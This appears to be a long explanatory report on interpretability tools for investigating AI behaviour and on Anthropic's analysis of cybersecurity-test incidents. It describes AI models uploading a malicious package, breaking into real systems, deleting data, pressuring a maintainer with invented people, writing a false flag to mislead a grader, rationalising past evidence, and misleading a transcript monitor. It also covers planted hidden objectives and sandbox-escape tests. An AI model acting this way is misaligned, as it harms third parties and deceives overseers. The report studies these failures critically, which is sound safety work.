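The title refers to a theory from neuroscience in which a small set of contents is available to many processes in the brain at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts their lens picks up play a similar role in a language model. When those concepts are suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. Most of what the model represents lies outside this set, so the lens would miss an influence that worked automatically. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers,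 and its basic version gives only single tokens. If it showed "test" in the bookshop run, the investigator couldn't tell whether the model thought the database was a test database or suspected that someone was testing the model.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build them from two copies of the model under study:

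1. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close, and trains the reconstructor at the same time.

The descriptions start out readable because the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude. They measure success by the share of variance explained, where 0 means the reconstructor does no better than predicting the average activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

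The typical error is confabulation. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no similar way to look up whether the model was "planning" something.

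Researchers disagree about whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the same kind of training made the descriptions more useful but also added unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a short training phase that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

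A description can also be specific enough to identify its activation and still be unreliable about any one detail, such as whether the bookshop agent noticed the dates. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent alternatives containing one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

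### Changing the activations

An investigator can test whether a representation affects what the model does by changing it. In steering, she adds a direction *v*, scaled by a chosen strength α, to the activation *h*, which becomes *h* + α*v*. In ablation, she removes the part of *h* that points along *v*. If *v* has length 1, *h* becomes *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. She then samples many continuations and compares the deletion rate with the usual rate and with the rate after a change of the same size in a random direction.

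Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA in this way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the activation at that point. When they added it with enough strength, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

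The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled. When the researchers replaced the activation instead of adding to it, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 didn't change. The same procedure worked consistently on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. If an intervention has no effect, the investigator may have chosen the wrong layer.

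In another test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. This produced many more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than just promoting certain words. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

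Interventions typically go wrong by doing more than the investigator meant. A strong intervention can produce activations that no real text would, and the model may then stop deleting databases because its output has become incoherent. The investigator therefore has to read the continuations as well as count how many include a deletion.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one particular output. Researchers first replace parts of the model with a dictionary of features that approximates them. They then run the prompt, estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drop the weak connections. The resulting diagram runs from the input to the output.

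Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum. A second computed only the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Combining an estimate in the low nineties with a final digit of 5 gave 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, the reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens.

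That is how schools teach addition, and the answer was right, so nothing in the transcript would make a reader doubt the explanation. The model had learned to describe addition from people's descriptions and to add by whatever method worked in training, so its explanation could be wrong without the model hiding anything.

The graphs describe the approximation, which doesn't fully match the model, and they don't explain why the model attends to some parts of the text and not others. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

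A graph is more convincing when another method gives the same result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a run in which Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculation tool that was rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question. An attribution graph showed the same thing, with the early answer outweighing the tool's. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. This reading is reasonable, but it relies on the NLA not mentioning deception earlier, and an NLA can miss things.

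### An audit with a known answer

In a real incident, nobody can look up the true cause afterwards. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore built a model with a hidden objective and asked other people to find it.

Developers train models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then taught it to act on 47 of the flaws and to conceal why. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even where the scoring was flawed.

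Four teams investigated without knowing any of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that more access helps, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two by having AI agents audit a model built in the same way. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without the training data. For example, they would get the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then find NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't help, apparently because their dictionaries had features for individual flaws but none for the general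 idea. The NLA didn't help agents find more of the individual flaws. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the fake study, often found it almost at once and gained nothing from the NLA.

The result depends somewhat on the grading, because the researchers had changed the grader to credit evidence from the model's internals as well as from training data. They also found that the output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular flaws but never reward models, so an auditor who had tried only that layer would have missed the objective.

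Internal methods have been less successful with other planted behaviours. In *AuditBench* (2026), AI agents used various tools to try to identify what researchers had hidden in a range of models, and the best tools needed no access to activations. Tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and left it at about 34% on another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answered clinical questions. All three internal methods helped uncover a bias about race, but steering made auditors worse at uncovering one about age. Ordinary questioning worked best on the models that most often mentioned the bias in their chain of thought.

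### Tests against the transcript alone

To find out what internals add, researchers have to compare an investigator who has them with one who has everything else. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request when logging is off and the risk is high. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false one, and some received no training in explanation. A language model saw ten decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict others:

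| Extra information | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution, best version | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graph | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradient attribution estimates how much the decision would change if one part of the input changed slightly. It was the only internal method that reliably helped, though the model's own explanation was at least as useful when it was truthful. The other methods mostly detected which items, such as "logging", were in the input, whether or not the rule used them. The margins of error are about two points either way. The model tested had two billion parameters and an artificial rule, so it differs greatly from an agent in a bookshop.

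Karvonen and colleagues ran a test closer to an investigator's problem, using behaviours that nobody had planted. A language model read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then judged whether the edit would change the behaviour substantially, without knowing the measured result. In some conditions it could also consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

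None of the tools improved the predictor's judgements. The researchers scored the predictor by how often it rated a true claim above a false one. On one of the two models they studied, the tools changed this score by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across a range of settings, and every margin of error included zero. Predictors from three developers gave the same overall result.

The tools changed individual answers, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped it. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier because they show up as something foreign to the conversation, like a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary failure,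 the cause is already in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

Some researchers defend internal tools as a source of ideas about what to test. Karvonen and colleagues also checked this claim, using four explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reached with an NLA. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked them to guess its cause. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But someone first had to notice and describe each behaviour, and internal tools may still help find odd cases among many transcripts.

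Bazzani and Mossing found one setting where descriptions of activations were clearly more useful than the text. Qwen3-8B, a small model, judged an essay writer's native language better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone. The benefit of using internals may partly depend on how capable the transcript's reader is.

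These comparisons should lower expectations of reading activations. They provide little evidence about interventions, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because changing the model's internals is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. The predictors were language models, and a human specialist might use the tools better.

### Would internals settle why a model acted?

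Evidence from a model's internals doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. It also allows a test that no change to the prompt can provide. In the case of the doubled instruction, where the request and a standing file each ordered the deletion, Halpern's definition lets the investigator hold other facts as they actually were. With access to the weights, she can do this literally. She removes the request, restores the activations through which the file could have acted to their values from the original run, and lets the model continue. If it no longer deletes the database, the request was the cause and the file had not contributed.

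But she has to know which activations those are, and there may be more than one good answer. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained very small networks on simple logical functions and listed every possible explanation of a certain kind. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit. If this happens in networks small enough to search completely, there is no obvious reason to expect a single answer in a model with billions of weights.

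The same problem affects dictionaries of features. Suppose one direction, (1, 0), stands for "temporary", another, (0, 1), for "database", and a third, (1, 1), for "temporary database". The activation (1, 1) can be described equally well as the sum of the first two or as the third alone. A sparse autoencoder will favour the third because it needs fewer terms, but that does not show which of these directions the model's later layers use.

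This matters less if all the good explanations give the same answer to the investigator's question. If one circuit runs through "temporary" and another through "temporary database", the deletion is due to the name in both cases. She should look for rival explanations that would change her conclusion, such as one in which the dates also played a part.

A model may represent a concept without that concept affecting its action. Suppose the probe gives a high score for "in use" just after the listing, and the model deletes the database in 60% of reruns. If the investigator ablates that direction and the rate stays at 60%, the information was present but probably made no difference. If the rate rises to 80%, the information had been making deletion less likely, though the model still deleted the database in most runs. Only the second result fits well with an agent that noticed the dates and put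 the task first. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the ablation provides evidence that reading the transcript can't.

Even then, we need a theory to connect a word we use for people, such as "noticed", to a number in a network. We usually say that someone believes something if their state responds to evidence and guides what they do in a range of situations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a similar approach to whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test. They accept that nobody can observe such a belief directly, so they changed conditions that ought to affect it. NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more or less often depending on which way they steered the model. This supports using the NLA to compare conditions, but a mention of testing in 20% of transcripts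 doesn't mean the model had a 20% belief that it was in a test.

Motives are harder still to establish. Claude Mythos Preview once had to do a task without macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its code that read "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions called the line a trick to mislead a grader. But the verbaliser is also a language model, and it might infer bad intent from the situation, as many human readers would, even if the activation didn't represent any. A better test would be to ablate the representation of a grader and see whether the false line disappears. If it did, that would show that the representation contributed to the behaviour. Showing that the model meant to mislead would also require evidence that it represented the line as false and as something the grader would believe.

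Gurnee and colleagues report an intervention of this kind. In some safety tests, their lens returned words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they ablated those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that the tests had not otherwise revealed. The model had apparently behaved better because it recognised the test, so its good conduct there was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

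When Anthropic investigates incidents, it uses a template lens alongside NLAs. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that the model represented a concept, but still describes its interpretability findings on Claude Mythos 5 as only weakly suggestive.

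### Access and length

Most investigators can't use these methods on the leading models, because the developers don't release the weights. Outsiders can practise on models with public weights, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs, but the findings may not apply to the model involved in the incident. They depend on the developer to run the tests on that model.

Long runs are hard to examine, even for the developer. In a model with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a run of a million tokens produces about 147 billion numbers, or 295 gigabytes at two bytes each. A computer can apply a probe to all of them, but an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing one layer of the run would take 500 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

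The investigator then has to choose where to look, and a poor choice can miss evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test, they sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a blackmail scenario, this method found fewer signs than appeared in the model's written reasoning, largely because the remarks about being tested took up a small part of a long answer.

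Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With windows of 256 tokens, a million-token run needs only about 3,900 descriptions. Averaging helped to catch a model inventing facts, because the signs of invention ran through the whole made-up passage, but it stopped helping once the window was longer than the passage. It also made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn. A choice made in a few tokens, like picking `orders_test` from a list, could also be lost in the average, so an investigator who already suspects a particular step should examine its tokens one by one.

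## A worked investigation: why Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package

During one of the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Anthropic has since read the transcript closely, questioned the model, resampled the run and examined the model's activations. Anthropic is judging a model it trained, and it also ran the test, designed the experiments and chose what to publish.

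### The exercise and the run

All four Anthropic incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left them connected to the internet, though the prompt ruled this out. The prompt didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do.

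Mythos 5's task was to attack a fictional company. By action 30 it had found credentials that got it onto the real internet, and by action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package that it expected the company to install. It then took more than 1,300 actions trying to get an account at the package registry, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The transcript Anthropic released is 1,022 pages long, according to Inc. Russia, and about 150 of those pages are taken up with CAPTCHAs.

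The package stayed online for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

### Three accounts in six weeks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) explained that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

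The July account did include awkward evidence. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and because it thought the 2026 date on the machines showed that somebody had staged the scene. (A model's training data ends before anyone uses the model, so a correct date can look invented.) Anthropic said that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

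A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning" and recklessness as the main failures of alignment. Anthropic still wrote only that the models "may have" read the evidence in a way that let them keep their belief, and that the false statement about internet access may have contributed. It listed what it didn't yet know, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

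Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) withdrew the July explanation, which had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It instead attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness.

The open connection is still a but-for cause of all four incidents, and closing it was the right repair. But it doesn't explain why the model carried on after seeing so many signs that its environment was real.

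### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic compared whether Mythos 5 described its tool outputs as real with whether it could have recognised them as real. In the original run, 72% of the reasoning steps described the outputs as part of a simulation, 27% didn't address whether they were real, and only three steps, or about 1%, clearly called them real. (Three out of almost 1,900 actions would be 0.2%, so the percentages apparently cover a subset of a few hundred.) Anthropic then showed each output by itself to fresh instances of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems.

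So the model could read the evidence correctly, but something about its situation stopped it. The gap between 1% and 79% overstates the effect, though. Anthropic asked the fresh instances directly whether each output was real, whereas the original model had to raise the question on its own. The fresh instances also didn't see the earlier context, which included the false assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance was a legitimate reason to doubt that the outputs were real.

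A simple calculation shows how much the prompt could excuse. Suppose it made a real connection only 1% likely, and each output was four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, an instance that started from even odds should put the chance of a real system at 80%, while one that had read the prompt should put it at 4%. Both would be reasoning correctly, so a single disagreement does not prove bias. After five such outputs, however, the instance with the prompt should put the chance at 91%, and Mythos 5 saw far more than five.

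This assumes that each output counts as separate evidence. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same outputs, so a model that was sure it was inside one could dismiss them all. But a replica with working payment pages, email services and a package registry would have been extraordinary to build for one exercise.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real or simulated. In five places it wrote that its next step would work either way. Anthropic notes that none of these remarks came while the model was considering a harmful action, so they are only weak evidence that it didn't care whether it hurt anyone.

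### What it admitted under questioning

Anthropic paused the saved run at several points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact. The share then stayed around 60% until about action 170, dropped to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package.

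Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. The answers show that the model could see the risk when asked, but the question itself directs attention to the danger, so the model may not have been weighing the risk when nobody asked.

Promising that the answer would be private raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%. Mythos 5 may suppress its concerns when it writes to people, or the offer of privacy may suggest that there is something to confess. A control could separate these explanations by asking the same question, with and without the promise, about a system that really is simulated. If the promise doubles admissions there too, the increase is weak evidence of concealment.

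Anthropic got more informative answers by asking the model why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, such as 10%. The model could resolve this conflict by giving up either the plan or the doubt. In 56% of cases it retreated to insisting that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it called its earlier estimate of 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%, though nobody had given it new evidence.

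Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief. But a model may have no settled belief to report, and its answers may follow the latest question. The answers changed mostly in one direction, which is better evidence of a bias towards continuing than of lying.

### Adding signs that the internet was real

Anthropic next edited the evidence and let the model continue for five turns. It did this at action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, and at action 67, when the model was about to commit to the upload. Some versions added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and others contained signs that it was fake.

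| Condition | What the model said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, action 67 | About 11% said the target might be real | About 45% acted outside the exercise |
| Signs of a real system, action 67 | 88% said so | Still about 45% |
| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | | None used the original route to upload; 22% looked for a simulated one |

In one rerun, the model wrote that this looked like the real registry or a very complete simulation, then wrote "proceeding regardless". At action 58, the added signs made no clear difference to what it did either.

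ASmall samples can miss real differences. With 40 runs per condition, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points, so a drop from 45% to 30% could go unnoticed. Still, what the model said changed a great deal while what it did hardly changed, which is not what one would expect if its view of the target was driving its choices.

The outright statement is hard to interpret. It described the host as live and "not a range replica" (a range is a practice network), which contradicts the model's own excuse almost word for word. Mythos 5 may have stopped because it finally accepted that real people could suffer, or because it took the statement as a notice from the organisers that this route was out of bounds. Its search for a simulated route in 22% of runs is consistent with both explanations.

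Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, none of the reruns stopped. When it was the last thing in the text, 90% stopped. That share fell to 55% when one turn of activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, meaning that the model tends to continue a course of action it has already begun. Recency might produce the same decline, since the newest text often influences the model most. After an early reminder, the transcript may also show the model disregarding it, and that sets an example for the next turn. An investigator could replace the turns after the reminder with harmless activity of the same length. If the reminder still became less effective, the cause would be distance rather than the model's own conduct.

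### Weak signs from the internals

Anthropic's interpretability tools gave some evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. In sentences where the model called the environment simulated, the template lens found representations of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text. NLAs produced descriptions of something being real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated, though the nearby text didn't say that anything was real.

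The 44 cases need a baseline. These systems were real, and the fresh instances had recognised most of the outputs as real, so we would expect the activations to contain some trace of this. "Real" can also just mean that a page works, as when one description mentioned a "real" checkout page. Anthropic reports reading these activations but not changing them, so it can't say whether a stronger representation of "real" would have stopped the upload.

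In 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 insisted that its actions were harmless, the NLAs repeatedly described it as rationalising. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing". As Anthropic says, this may just summarise the text, since the model was probably going to continue and was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

### Which explanations survive

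Five explanations could account for the upload, and each makes a prediction that Anthropic's data can at least partly test:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | Actions follow the model's honest estimate of whether the target is real | An outright statement ended the original route | Strong hints changed its words but not its actions |
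| Biased reading | The model judges the same output differently when it has a task to finish | Fresh instances called 79% of outputs real | They lacked the misleading prompt |
| Indifference | The model proceeds even when it admits possible harm | "Proceeding regardless" | It mostly stood down when told plainly |
| Momentum | Interruptions work, then wear off | Stops fell from 90% to 40% | There was no momentum yet when it chose the plan |
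| Deceit | Public statements differ from private ones and from the internals | Private admissions doubled; NLAs hinted at doubts | The gaps have other explanations, and it hid no evidence |

The July version of sincere error, in which the model reasonably mistook the internet for a simulation, is a weak explanation. It can explain the first few dozen actions, but not a run of many hours in which the model took nearly every sign that the internet was real as a sign that the simulation was realistic.

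A weaker version of this explanation is still possible. The added hints may have raised the model's estimate that the target was real from 1% to, say, 10%, which would be enough for it to write that the target might be real and still expect a simulation. In that case the model was sincere but reckless, because a 10% chance of breaking into a stranger's computer is a good reason to stop. Anthropic's experiment doesn't distinguish this from indifference. An investigator could do so by adding evidence in small steps, asking the model for a probability in one set of reruns and counting the attacks in another. A model that weighs the risk should attack less often as the probability rises, while an indifferent one should keep attacking at the same rate until it is nearly certain the target is real.

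Biased reading and momentum are also hard to separate, because a model that has taken 500 actions on a plan has both a stake in the plan and a long context that favours continuing it. One test would be to give a fresh instance the full history, including the false prompt, but present it as another agent's work. If that instance recognised that the agent was on the real internet, the problem would be how the model treats its own conduct. If it didn't, the misleading context would be enough to explain the error.

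Deceit is the hardest explanation to confirm because confirming it requires evidence that the model represented its own statements as false. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. The data best support the explanation that the model read the evidence in a biased way and was willing to act on whatever doubt was left.

### The same model in another test

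A separate incident casts doubt on the idea that plain facts would have stopped Mythos 5. In July 2026 AISI gave the model a simulated network to break into, this time deliberately giving it internet access. It failed, then submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even when AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, telling the model this did not reduce the rate of attacks at all.

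This seems at odds with the PyPI reruns, where one line was enough to stop the model from taking its original route. But the situations differ. The PyPI line described a network connection and appeared among the outputs of the model's own tools, and the model was at a different stage of a different task. AISI also found that Mythos 5 often decided during its attacks that the targets were simulated, so it may have dismissed the warning for the same reason. However, it frequently acknowledged that an action would do harm and then took it. That is stronger evidence of indifference than anything in the PyPI transcript, and it makes sincere error seem even weaker as a general explanation of this model's behavior.

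### Claude Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs of a single exercise, but apparently for a different reason. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as the real company, and it found the company's website after a long, unsuccessful attack on the practice system. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it openly described the site and its users as real.

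When questioned later, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded in every case that the permission did not extend that far. While acting, the model had questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns.

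The reruns support this distinction between reality and permission. Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system in about 69% of them. Adding a public record that showed an established business barely changed the rate, to 67%, which is unsurprising because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading without changing anything. A firm message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

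So Opus 4.7's stated reason matches its behaviour much better than Mythos 5's does. Opus 4.7 was still reckless to attack. When asked to divide its confidence among several possibilities, it gave an average probability of 25% to the company being real and unrelated to the exercise.

A reminder about permission might help both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but a clearer sign that the target is real would not help Opus 4.7.

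### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic found the third incident somewhat reassuring. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, had broken into a third party's system, recognised a real company's name and stopped on its own. It was the newest of the three models, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

The reruns were much less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment of recognition and allowed up to ten further actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every further ten actions, half the runs would stop within about 120 actions. But many would never stop if a model that ignores the evidence once tends to keep ignoring it. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

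The company's name did matter, since the rate fell to zero when a fictitious name replaced it. The rate rose to 100% when Anthropic inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that the system was real. Inserting a neutral sentence also raised the rate, to 14%, so part of the increase may come from inserting any sentence at all.

After its practice target shut down automatically at 24 hours, this model had also spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was genuine. It judged 31% of the evidence to be real and 38% to be simulated, while fresh instances judged 66% to be real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns of that stretch.

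The model seems to have uploaded the package partly because it had no way to end a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic changed the instructions to allow this, the model gave up in every rerun that started when it discovered its target was gone. When it got the option only later, while deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns. The fourth incident supports this explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abort, and failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's machine. Anthropic has examined that run only briefly.

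The NLAs also seemed to detect the research model rationalising. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew the target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210 and in none of the answers where the model stopped. This difference may be weak evidence. If the comparison used only the other 15 answers, a sign that appears about 5% of the time would be absent from all 15 nearly half the time by chance.

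### Rebuilding the scene for other models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to learn whether its other models would do the same. In a broken capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked.

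In every case where a model did serious harm, it had correctly stated that some part of the scene was fake. These simulations therefore can't distinguish a model that behaves badly only in simulations from one that would mistake the real world for a simulation and behave badly there too. The program that ran the tests was also set up to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often it would occur in ordinary use.

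Anthropic's figures don't quite support its statement that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the replications. In tests of whether models would try to escape a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Newer models also didn't do better in every test. When Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript from just before its attack on a neighbouring system, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time.

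The rates also depend on what the grader counts. In one experiment, Mythos 5 went ahead on the next turn in about 77% of replays from action 67. In another experiment from the same point, it acted outside the exercise within five turns in about 45% of replays. This difference shows why Anthropic advises giving more weight to comparisons between conditions than to absolute rates.

Newer models misbehaved less in later tests, but the reason is unclear. In Siren, a test that Anthropic published in November 2026, models did routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 misused material from outside in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). But Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newest models also mentioned that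 they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers don't know whether the newest models were careful because of their training or because they suspected a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree on the same question about the GitHub attack, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

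Anthropic also looked for training that might have produced the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

### Reasoning that persuades the monitor

Anthropic ran its monitoring tools on the three transcripts it had studied in depth. The filters that block hacking in its released models would have stopped all three runs at the start. Auto mode, which checks each action its coding agent takes, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that attack looked so much like a normal exercise.

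The most instructive failure involved a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left just the actions and outputs. The model's repeated claim that everything was simulated had led the monitor to conclude that nobody was getting hurt.

Anthropic's own staff had believed the same claim in July. That is a reason for an investigator to read the actions first without the reasoning, and write down what they suggest, before reading the model's explanation. This would not have worked for the research model, though. The monitor raised an alarm only because that model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning, so removing the reasoning would have hidden the evidence.

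### What others have checked

Outsiders can test part of this because Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript. Anyone can recount how often the model called its environment simulated and dispute the labels. Repeating the experiments requires access to the model, and examining the activations requires access to its weights. Anthropic has not released transcripts of the other incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628*, Anthropic also did not say when the PyPI run took place, so it is unclear how long the break-in went unnoticed.

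Language models did much of the labelling, and Anthropic acknowledges that its staff couldn't check every result. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The September revision counts in the company's favour, since it replaced a flattering explanation with a less flattering one. But the same researchers also reached the reassuring conclusions, such as that this is not a new kind of misalignment, and those deserve as much scrutiny as the rest.

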